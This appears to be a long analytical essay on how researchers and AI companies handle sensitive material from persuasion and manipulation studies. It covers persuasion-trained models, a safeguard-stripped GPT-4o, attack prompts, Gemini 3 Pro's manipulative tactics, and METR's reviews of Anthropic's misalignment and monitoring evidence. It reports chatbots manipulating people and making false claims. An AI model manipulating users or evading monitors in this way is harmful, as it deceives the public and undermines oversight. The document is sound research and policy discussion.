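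Recruiting through charities can also put pressure on survivors, because someone who depends on a charity for shelter may find it hard to refuse an interview it suggests. The researchers state that participation was voluntary, and an interviewer can make this more convincing by promising not to tell the charity who declined. The paper labels some quotations with the speaker's nationality and the town where the compound stood. If the compound was large, an outsider could not identify anyone from these details, but a former boss might recognise the speaker from the story. Naming the country instead of the town would have been safer and would barely have weakened the argument.

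### Warning the AI companies

The researchers found that the commercial safeguards they tested did little to prevent this kind of misuse. They reported this to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, about four months before the paper became public and a year before it appeared at USENIX Security. They do not mention any response from the companies. They also recommended ways to spot scams and to help people find out whether they are talking to an AI.

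OpenAI has since reported acting against similar scams. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ban on a network that had used OpenAI's models to run a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers a group in Cambodia that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Neither case shows that the researchers' warning had any effect.

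Advance notice works best for an ordinary software flaw, which a company can repair before criminals read about it. This problem is harder to fix, because developers also have legitimate reasons to ask a model to play a human character, such as writing fiction, and a scammer's friendly message looks like anyone else's. The warning was still worth giving, since it took almost no effort and gangs were already using these models. It would have been more useful to the public if the researchers had stated whether each company replied, because readers cannot tell which companies ignored the warning and which answered privately.

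The team withheld the AI partner's code and the interview notes, partly to prevent misuse and partly to protect the people involved. The conference's reviewers, who check whether other people can reproduce a paper's results, could therefore examine the tests of safety filters but not the week-long experiment (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026, *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*).

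## Persuasion-trained models and attack prompts: who may hold and use them

The romance-scam researchers did not release their AI partner's code, partly to keep criminals from using it. Studies of political persuasion produce similar materials, including models trained to change people's minds and records of which conversations succeeded. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, have built one of the largest such collections with colleagues at Oxford and other universities. They published their code and most of their numerical data, but almost none of the conversations.

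### What training for persuasion achieved

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. They counted 76,977 participants across three experiments, but many people joined more than one. In the version accepted by the journal *Science*, they reported 42,357 separate individuals. The average shift of about 10 points that Simon summarised comes from this study.

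Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a separate scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score.

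Imitation made no detectable difference to persuasion, although it raised the share of accurate claims by about five percentage points. The scoring model added 2.3 points to the average effect of 7.3 for two open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It also lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller of the two, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on an average of 9.8.

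A plain instruction to argue with facts and evidence increased persuasion about as much as the training did, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The instruction could also reduce accuracy more than the training did. With it, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A language model checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Anyone could write such an instruction, so keeping the trained models private restricts only part of what makes a chatbot persuasive.

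The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims in the other groups were a by-product of making more claims. The finding is useful, but the researchers had to mislead people deliberately to get it.

Three bodies approved the study: an Oxford departmental ethics committee, a research assurance board at AISI, and MIT's committee on human subjects. Participants learned from the consent form that they might talk to an AI, and received a debrief at the end. About 19% of the 466,769 claims, or roughly 89,000, were mostly inaccurate, and no standard text could correct them all. But a team that rates every claim for accuracy can also send each participant a list of the false ones they were told. This would be worthwhile because between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after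 a month.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved people about 13 points towards a policy position, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary crowd workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The 43 debaters who returned reached 9.7 points after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed.

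When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This fading makes the study easier to justify. However, unlike Kalla's chatbot, which argued against each participant's own view, the persuaders pushed everyone towards the same ten positions, so the remaining shifts did not cancel one another out.

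In the last of the four experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, they talked to an AI or to a canvasser from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and AI by 21.3p. Together, the canvassers and AI persuaded participants to give roughly £390 more than they otherwise would have. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably affected a new decision to donate.

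Google DeepMind's researchers invented their charities, which left it unclear what happened to the money people "donated". With a real charity, the donations do some good, and Save the Children is a less divisive cause than a political campaign. But someone who gave because of a false claim about what £1 can buy has still lost a little money. A team can prevent this by paying everyone the full bonus afterwards and still passing on their donations. With 2,888 participants, that would have cost at most £2,888.

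Real political actions are harder to undo. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, reports that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The petitions were on issues such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament, so signatures from an experiment could strengthen a live campaign. At a minimum, researchers should offer to help participants remove their names once participants know the purpose of the conversation.

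The Oxford committee and AISI's board also approved the 2026 study, and all participants gave informed consent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also avoided asking participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. That was a sensible reason to delay the question, but it no longer applied once a participant had finished.

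### What the researchers released and withheld

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) released their aggregated data and analysis code, and put the full prompts in the paper's supplement. They withheld the raw conversations to protect privacy, and referred readers to a project page for current information about access. Their data statement does not mention the trained models. They could not release the scoring model's weights because they built it from GPT-4o through the training service of OpenAI, which keeps the weights of models trained that way.

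For the 2026 study, the team released the data behind its results, the analysis code, the exact system prompts (the standing instructions given to the AI) and 24 example conversations, about one in every 800. An AISI policy prohibits sharing the remaining conversations with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues say this is because the transcripts often contain personal data, and because transcripts labeled with how much each person was persuaded could be used to train persuasion models.

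The 2025 results support the second reason, since the scoring model was trained on that kind of record. They also suggest that a narrower restriction, releasing the transcripts without the ratings, might be enough. Training a model to copy successful conversations produced no detectable gain. The gain came from the scoring model, which needed data on how far people's views had moved. Transcripts alone therefore seem much less useful to a propagandist, though a better attempt at imitation might still work. The researchers would also have to ensure that nobody could match the transcripts to the individual ratings they had already published.

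Withholding the transcripts prevents outsiders from checking how much of the AI's persuasion was manipulation, though they can still recalculate how much it persuaded people. Participants' own impressions are little help, because the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to whether participants felt the partner had lied. The conversations themselves have to be read or analysed with software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could allow this without handing over copies, by running outside researchers' code on the transcripts and returning only totals. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI calls for transparency about how models are trained, and it could begin by being more transparent about its own studies.

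The privacy argument is sound, but training the scoring model had already required the researchers to send some of the conversations to OpenAI. About half of these came with personal information, such as the participant's age, political party and reasons for their view. A contract can limit what a company does with such data, and a similar contract could bind a university. Future teams could also send less personal information, since tailoring the arguments to individuals added only about 0.4 points in the 2025 study, and profiling had also added little on Reddit.

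AISI is part of the government of the people it studied. Hackenburg and colleagues list nation states among the powerful actors who might use persuasive AI to extend their influence, and a government with tens of thousands of records of what changes its citizens' minds would be well placed to do so. I know of no sign that anyone has misused these records. Still, people outside government should have a say in who uses them, and the institute should publish a log of each use and the date when it will delete the records.

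### The model without safeguards

Persuasion training makes a model better at arguing, whereas removing its safeguards makes it less likely to refuse to argue for things its developer doesn't want it to promote. For the first of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Four of the paper's nine authors were at FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. The team was testing whether AI could convince people of false claims as easily as true ones. If the chatbot had kept refusing to lie, a small effect might have shown only that OpenAI's safeguards worked.

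The modified model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o did the same and was about as persuasive.

The team could have used simulated users to test how willing the standard model was to comply before recruiting anyone. An ethics committee could reasonably require such a trial before it lets participants talk to a model without safeguards. The trial would sometimes show that researchers do need a model without safeguards. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of cases, so researchers could not use the ordinary version to measure how persuasive it would be if it complied.

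GPT-4o is a closed model, so modified versions ordinarily stay on OpenAI's servers, where both OpenAI and the account holder can shut them down. Participants could reach the model only as a partner in a text conversation, with instructions already in place. Otherwise, a participant could ask a model that lacks safeguards for something much more dangerous than an argument about chemtrails. A second model that blocks replies on any other subject would reduce the risk further. The account holder should delete the modified model when the experiment ends, since its only remaining use would be in another study, which should have its own review.

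### Ways of sharing restricted material

When researchers release material openly, as with the UK studies' code, anyone can download and check it, but the researchers can never take it back. Those who decide against open release have several other choices.

A request form gives a dataset's owners a little more control, because they can see who wants a copy and turn people away. *sharetrawl*, a dataset of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, has such a form on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The form is a weak barrier for *sharetrawl* because the conversations came from public links that others could also find. It would better protect transcripts that exist nowhere else.

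A data-use agreement adds a contract limiting what the recipient may do. Medical researchers have long used such agreements. To obtain MIMIC, a collection of anonymised hospital records from Boston, they must take a course in research ethics and promise not to identify patients or pass on the data. These terms would suit persuasion transcripts well, and a university would have strong reasons to keep to them. They would not deter someone who lied about their identity, so the owner also has to check applicants. AISI's policy currently rules out such an agreement for its transcripts.

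With a hosted interface, people can use the material without holding a copy. The UK researchers used their own scoring model this way, sending text to OpenAI's servers and receiving scores. They could let outsiders do the same, and cut off anyone who abused it. But an attacker who can get a score for every draft reply has most of the benefit of holding the model, so the host would need to limit requests. A few hundred requests would be enough to study which replies the model scores highly, but too few to run a campaign.

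The remaining option is to withhold the material, as AISI does with all but 24 of the 2026 transcripts. This protects best against misuse by outsiders, but it means only the original team can check its work.

Different materials from the same study can need different arrangements. The table applies this to the 2025 study.

| Material | Possible harm if released | What replication loses if withheld | Proportionate arrangement |
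|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Slight, since anyone could write similar ones | The ability to repeat the experiment | Open release |
| Trained weights (open models that imitated persuasive conversations) | Might repeat participants' words; little added persuasion | A direct test of the same models | Hosted interface, or open release after tests for leaked text |
| Scoring model | Could make many small chatbots more persuasive | A check on which replies it favours and why | Hosted interface with few requests per person |
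| Transcripts | Reveal political views and private details; with ratings, could train persuasion models | Checks on accuracy and manipulation | Data-use agreement, with the ratings removed |
| Message templates (fixed 200-word arguments that some participants read) | Slight, since they persuaded less than conversations did | The comparison between reading and conversation | Open release, with any false claims corrected |
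| Participant identifiers (account numbers from the recruitment site) | Could connect a person with their political views | Almost nothing, if random codes show who took part twice | No release, and deletion after any follow-up |

Here, the scoring model that ranks replies needs tighter control than the models trained to persuade by imitation, because it can make a chatbot that somebody else built more persuasive. The imitation-trained models were no more persuasive than the versions without that training.

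The table omits attack prompts because public models argue about politics without them. Attack prompts need different handling from ordinary system prompts because each one exploits a weakness in a particular product. The company needs the exact text immediately to fix the weakness, while other researchers can usually manage with a general description and a success rate. Researchers may be unable to repeat the result after a model update even if they have the exact text, so withholding it does limited harm to science. A journal editor or a government institute could keep a sealed copy in case anyone disputes the finding. Once the company has withdrawn the model or fixed the weakness, the researchers can publish the prompt if tests show that it no longer works on other models.

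### Whether withholding slows misuse

Sceptics argue that withholding these materials achieves little, because models that anyone can use are already very persuasive. The UK studies provide good evidence for this. In 2026, publicly available models with a published strategy beat champion debaters, without any persuasion training by the researchers. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human length and speed, so it probably came from the amount of information the AI delivered, which requires no secret technique. The scoring model, the most effective product of the 2025 training, made the commercial models barely more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, removing the safeguards added almost no persuasive power.

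The scoring model may also be of limited use to many attackers, because it learned to predict changes of opinion rather than behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a fraudster seeking a payment or a campaign seeking votes cannot assume that a reply chosen to change opinions will help. Political campaigns that exchange messages with voters can also collect their own records of what works without ethics committee approval.

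The other side replies that tested materials save an attacker work. An attacker can easily get a hundred arguments from a chatbot, but needs people, money and time to find out which of them change minds. At £12 an hour, roughly what the 2026 study paid, 56,283 conversations of nine minutes would cost about £100,000 in participants' pay alone. That would probably be too expensive for a small extremist group, though a government could easily afford it.

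Such a group also has the most to gain. Companies can monitor and ban people who use commercial models, but nobody else can switch off a model that runs on the group's own computer. The scoring model raised the effect of this kind of small model by about half. Hackenburg and colleagues think a scoring model with more replies to choose from would work even better.

Withholding ways around a model's safeguards is pointless if public models will argue for anything, as most of those in the conspiracy experiments did. If more companies train their models to refuse as often as GPT-5.2 did, attack prompts and modified models will become more useful to attackers, and the case for keeping them private will get stronger.

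I think the sceptics are right about prompts and fixed messages, and the other side is right about the scoring model and the transcripts with ratings. Withholding the model and transcripts will not stop a determined government, but it does hinder smaller groups. It also lets researchers change their minds later, which open release does not.

Those who restrict access to persuasion-trained models and attack prompts should plan to review the restrictions, because these materials age quickly. The small model with the scoring system moved people about 9 points in the 2025 study, while ordinary commercial models moved them about 13 in the 2026 study. The comparison is rough because the issues differed, but a model that seemed worth restricting in 2025 may soon be weaker than models anyone can download. AISI's policy, as the 2026 paper describes it, has no end date. A review every year or two would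 let outside researchers see the materials once they were no longer useful to attackers, although the personal details in the transcripts would still need protection.

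## What laboratories publish: aggregate results, withheld detail and outside checking

The UK institute withheld most of its transcripts but published enough numbers for other researchers to repeat its calculations. A company testing its own product has more reasons to withhold information, because a bad result can hurt sales and a detailed one can help competitors. Google DeepMind published results of its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro in three documents between November 2025 and March 2026. Each was more detailed than the last, so readers can see what the earlier ones left out.

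### One evaluation in three documents

The shortest is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a summary released with the model that November. It covers manipulation in one row of a table. According to that row, the model was better at changing people's minds than a comparison without generative AI, was not significantly better than earlier models, and did not reach the company's alert thresholds. These are scores that signal a model may soon be dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The row gives no sample size, effect size or method, so readers have to trust the results or consult the longer report.

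Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which the company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards. The company compared how many people in each group changed their views, signed a petition or were willing to donate. A reader can judge from this description whether the design was sensible, but can't repeat the analysis.

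Even the sample size is unclear. The company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported 421 people with a chatbot and 189 with flashcards "for each model". But those numbers add up to 610, the stated total for the whole study. The 421 were probably divided between the two chatbots, which would make three groups of about 200.

This matters for the claim that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than its predecessor. For an outcome that about half of people show, the margin of error on the difference between the two chatbots would be nearly 10 percentage points with about 210 people per chatbot, and about 7 points with 421. In either case, the new model could have been five points more effective without the study detecting it. "No significant difference" is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that the two models were equally persuasive.

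The card also left out an unfavourable result, which Google DeepMind disclosed in the longer report. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate and when asked only to help someone reach a decision. One explanation for the omission is that the company bases its thresholds on how far a model changes beliefs and behaviour, and it had no evidence that the extra tactics worked. But someone who read only the card would probably conclude that the new model was no more manipulative than the old one, when it was more manipulative by one of the company's two measures.

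The third document is the March 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues, which covers 10,101 participants. It gives the counts behind each result, so anyone can redo the statistics. It also describes how the researchers checked the language model that counted manipulative tactics against 5,401 human labels on 499 chatbot replies. The paper was the first publication to show how often Gemini 3 Pro used the tactics with real people, but it does not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of the increase between the two models is still unpublished.

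| What a reader can find | Model card | Safety report | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | No number | 610 | 10,101 |
| Effect on people | One sentence | A chart and a summary | Counts and statistical tests |
| Frequency of manipulative tactics | Nothing | Higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rates | 30.3% of replies with instructions to manipulate, 8.8% without |
| Alert threshold | "Not reached" | "Not near", no value in the text | Not discussed |
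| Outside testing for manipulation | Nothing | About 75,000 prompts, testers unnamed | Not discussed |

The paper also raises a question about the decision to release the model. The human study in the November report used petitions and donations in one country, and the company concluded that the results were not near its alert thresholds. Four months later, Akbulut and colleagues reported that results in one domain or country do not predict results in another, and that the chatbot had its largest effect in finance.

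The company measured efficacy as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. In the 2026 policy studies, 31% of people who read the cards changed sides, compared with about 49% of those whose chatbot was instructed to manipulate. The odds were 31 to 69 and 49 to 51, a ratio of about 2.1. The same calculation for finance gives about 3.5. Outsiders can't tell whether 3.5 would have set off the alert, because the company has not stated the threshold in the text of any of the three documents.

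An odds ratio without the underlying percentages can also mislead. A ratio of 2.1 could mean a rise from 31% to 49%, or from 2% to a little over 4%. The first would be a large effect on a population and the second a small one, so a company that publishes the ratio should also publish the percentages.

The outside test is the hardest part of the November report to check. Unnamed testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and Google DeepMind described the rate of overtly harmful replies as low. A rate of 1% would mean about 750 harmful replies. Publishing the actual rate would not have helped anyone misuse the model. Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain the "full results" of its evaluations, but this report omits both that rate and the frequency of manipulative tactics.

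### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Google DeepMind has a formal threshold for manipulation and kept the category in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, included a similar category, persuasion, among the four it tracked. Each new model's system card, OpenAI's equivalent of a model card, therefore included a persuasion rating. In 2024, GPT-4o was rated "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, planning to address the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

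OpenAI's decision has some justification. The framework is for severe harm, and the experiments in earlier sections give little sign that a persuasive chatbot causes harm comparable to that of a biological weapon. Later evidence on hidden persuasion over eight weeks also supports giving persuasion a lower priority. But the replacement measures produce a different kind of information. OpenAI has published several investigations of scam networks, which can show that criminals used a model but not how persuasive it was or whether the next model is more persuasive.

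In 2024, Anthropic published an experiment comparing arguments by its models with arguments by people, which Akbulut and colleagues cite as an early case of a developer addressing the subject. Anthropic's main public account of severe risks, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), assesses misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment could include a model manipulating its own developers, but the report does not separately assess how effectively Anthropic's models manipulate the public.

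Outsiders can fill part of this gap without a company's help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, tested whether commercial models would try to persuade people to do things like commit crimes. Many had readily complied in earlier tests. The newer GPT and Claude models did better, and the newer Gemini models did worse. Because the same testers applied the same idea to three companies' models, the results can be compared in a way that the companies' own documents hardly allow. But the test only measures whether a model will try to persuade, so finding out whether it succeeds still requires recruiting people.

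### The European Code of Practice

European rules provide for more disclosure, though mostly to a regulator. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code that summer, but Meta refused.

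Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory to this chapter must assess. The Code defines it as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, with particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the Code, like the AI Act, mainly addresses harmful outcomes. A model that constantly tried to manipulate people but always failed would therefore be of limited concern under the Code.

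A signatory has to:

- evaluate the model for manipulation with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable;
- bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it has shown the model to be as safe as one already assessed or has searched for evaluators and found none;
- send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, including all relevant results, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
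- publish a summary of the report where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

The company may remove material from the public summary to protect its safeguards or commercial secrets, but in the report to the AI Office it may redact only what national security law requires. The public summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards. Google DeepMind's November report would probably meet this requirement, and the single row in the model card arguably comes close.

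The Code therefore does little to help an outside scientist check a result. Its advantage is that OpenAI, as a signatory, must assess manipulation for the European AI Office even if it removes persuasion from its own framework, so the office may hold test results that the public has never seen.

Five samples are too few to check a rate. Suppose each sample was a single reply from the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. With instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic, so the chance that none of the five would contain one is about 16% (0.697⁵). Without the instructions, the chance would be about 63%. Whole conversations would be more informative, and the AI Office can learn more by requesting additional samples.

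The AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce the rules for these models, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. Before then, a company that sent a thin report risked little more than informal criticism. The Code remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### How an average can reveal one person's answer

Researchers often publish only averages to protect participants' privacy, but a second average can undo that protection.

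Suppose 20 people in a persuasion study rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers publish an average of 62. After the debriefing, one person withdraws. The researchers delete that person's record and publish a corrected average of 60 for the other 19. Anyone can now work out the deleted answer:

20 × 62 − 19 × 60 = 1,240 − 1,140 = 100

The person who withdrew had given the policy the highest possible rating, and a colleague who knows who dropped out now knows this too. Withdrawing exposed the participant's answer, even though the right to withdraw was supposed to protect them.

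Rounding helps a little. If the researchers had rounded both averages to the nearest whole number, the missing score could be anything from 81 to 100, which still shows strong support.

Many organisations publish nothing about groups below a minimum size, such as ten people. This prevents the simplest leaks, such as an average over three people. It would not have helped here, because groups of 20 and 19 are both above the minimum. The rule can also fail within a single table. For example, a study might recruit 50 people from three clubs and publish the overall total, along with totals for the clubs that contributed 25 and 22 people. A reader could subtract both clubs' totals from the overall total and recover the figures for the remaining three people. To prevent this, the researchers would have to hide a second club's figures or leave out the overall total.

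The easiest remedy for withdrawals is to wait. A team that publishes only once, after a deadline for withdrawals, never creates the pair of averages. A team that has already published can collect several withdrawals and correct the figures for all of them together.

A stronger protection is to add random noise to each published figure. In the standard version, differential privacy, a number called epsilon limits how much one person's data can affect what the researchers publish. Changing one person's answer can make any published result at most e^epsilon times as likely, or about 2.7 times with an epsilon of 1. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but requires more noise.

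The necessary noise depends on how far one person can move the result. In a group of 20, changing one answer from 0 to 100 moves the average by 5 points. A common method adds noise with a typical size of 5 divided by epsilon, so with an epsilon of 1 the published average would typically be off by 5 points. This gives the person who withdrew strong protection, because anyone trying to recover the missing score has to multiply the first average by 20, which turns an error of 5 points into one of 100.

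But an error of 5 points would ruin a study of 20 people meant to detect an effect of 10. In a group of 1,000, one person can move the average by only 0.1 points, so the noise would hardly matter. Large manipulation evaluations could therefore use this method with almost no loss of accuracy. The romance-scam study had only 22 participants, too few for this method, so its team would do better to publish one set of averages and never revise them for a single person. Each additional figure also weakens the protection. Two averages with an epsilon of 1 each allow a combined factor of about 7.4, so a team should decide beforehand how many breakdowns it will publish.

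### Why transcripts identify people without names

Adding noise to published numbers can protect people's privacy, but there is no good equivalent for a conversation. In 2006, the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from her searches, which included local services and people with her surname.

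A conversation with a chatbot usually contains more personal detail than a list of searches. Someone discussing a health supplement may mention working nights as a nurse, having twins and moving to a particular town last spring. Thousands of people fit each detail, but perhaps only one fits all three. Anyone who knows her could recognise her and read the rest of the conversation, including what she thinks of her employer. A stranger could try to identify her by searching for the same details on social media. In the Reddit experiment, a language model guessed people's age, location and politics from their old posts, and the same method would work on a published transcript.

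Software that removes names, addresses and telephone numbers from a transcript misses most of the other details that could identify a participant, such as her town or job. A careful editor could replace those details, but every change makes the transcript less useful as evidence. If a chatbot frightened a participant by bringing up her mother's cancer, a reader who sees only "a relative's health problem" can't judge how cruel the tactic was.

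A company therefore has a good reason not to put its conversations on a public website, even though the researchers who ran the conspiracy experiments published theirs that way. But that reason doesn't justify withholding percentages, thresholds or the number of people in each group.

### What outsiders can check without the transcripts

Critics of aggregate reporting object that outsiders can't check a bare total. A company might report that its model used manipulative tactics in 9% of replies, having chosen what counted as manipulation, which prompts to send, which version of the model to test and which result to put in the summary. Each choice can be reasonable and still favour the company, and readers can't detect any of them from the percentage alone.

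Preregistration deals with some of this. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan that gives the number of participants, the main outcome and how they will analyse it. They can't then quietly replace a disappointing outcome with a better one. A company's plan should also include the alert threshold. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the company set it before or after seeing the results.

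A company that does not want to reveal its threshold or prompts in advance can still commit to them. It can run a document containing them through a hash function, which produces a short code, and publish the code before the test. A reviewer who is later shown the document can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. The company should add a long random string to the document before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could try every plausible threshold until one produced the right code.

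Preregistration can't show that the data are genuine, and a company could register five studies and publish only the one with the best results. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development but published results from human participants only for the final one. That was probably the right choice, since people would use that version. A public list of all the tests would let readers check that the company did not choose it because its results looked better.

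A company can also publish its methods and hold back only the prompts. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a November 2026 article by Ryan, reports that Anthropic advises developers to document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results, to report statistical uncertainty and to check AI graders against human experts. Anthropic also warned that even the order of the answer options can change a score. A model card with one sentence on manipulation falls well short of this advice.

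An outside team that knows the methods can write its own prompts and repeat the test. If it gets a similar result, the original prompts probably did not matter much. If it gets a different one, it won't know whether the company made a mistake or simply used different wording. The company can make a disagreement easier to interpret by writing several sets of prompts at the start and reporting how much results varied between them. A rate that goes from 5% to 40% depending on the wording needs more explanation than one that stays near 9%.

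Neither approach tells outsiders whether the company interpreted its raw evidence correctly. For that, someone independent has to look at it.

### What METR learned from withheld evidence

The best recent evidence about confidential reviewers comes from outside manipulation research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For a March 2026 review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

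The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

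A reader of the public report could not have reached that judgement. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the omissions, since an example of monitoring that failed could help a person or a model evade it. But the cases in which a safeguard failed are often both the most dangerous to publish and the most damaging to a company's reputation, so leaving them out can make the company look better even if nobody intended it. In a manipulation evaluation, the conversations most worth withholding would be those in which the chatbot did the most harm.

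Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report and described their own review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. Knowing about the veto could still have influenced them, but they seem not to have been afraid of it, since they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

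Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided internal data and interviews with staff, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

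More access therefore made the review better informed but harder for anyone else to check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is reasonable for research methods but would be much weaker for a manipulation evaluation, because a competitor gains little from learning how many people changed their minds.

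The deeper access changed what the public learned. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody has been able to discuss publicly whether Gemini 3 Pro has crossed a similar threshold for manipulation, because no such threshold is public.

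### The terms a reviewer needs

METR began its October and November reviews under older terms. On 15 October, five days before the first review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was loosening its control over what METR publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have laptops, office space and access to internal systems, and that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

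UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish, while METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas METR is there by agreement and would lose most of its evidence if the agreement ended.

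Some critics think confidential review is the wrong goal for now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too immature for auditors to verify companies' claims. Without settled methods, a reviewer's verdict rests on judgement that others can't examine, and the field can't develop standards from verdicts alone.

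Cotra's argument applies less to manipulation than to loss of control, because manipulation can be measured with randomised experiments. The method is old and well understood, and an outsider who has the counts can recalculate the effect without trusting anyone's judgement. Her argument does apply to the threshold, since there is no accepted method for deciding how much persuasion is too much. Companies therefore have a reason to publish their thresholds and the reasoning behind them, which contain no personal data or instructions for manipulating people.

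The transcripts still need a confidential reviewer, but sharing them raises a privacy problem that mostly doesn't arise in METR's work. A company can't waive its participants' privacy the way it can choose to share its own secrets. Researchers therefore have to disclose in the consent form that independent reviewers may read the conversations. If they don't, they may need to go back and ask participants for permission.

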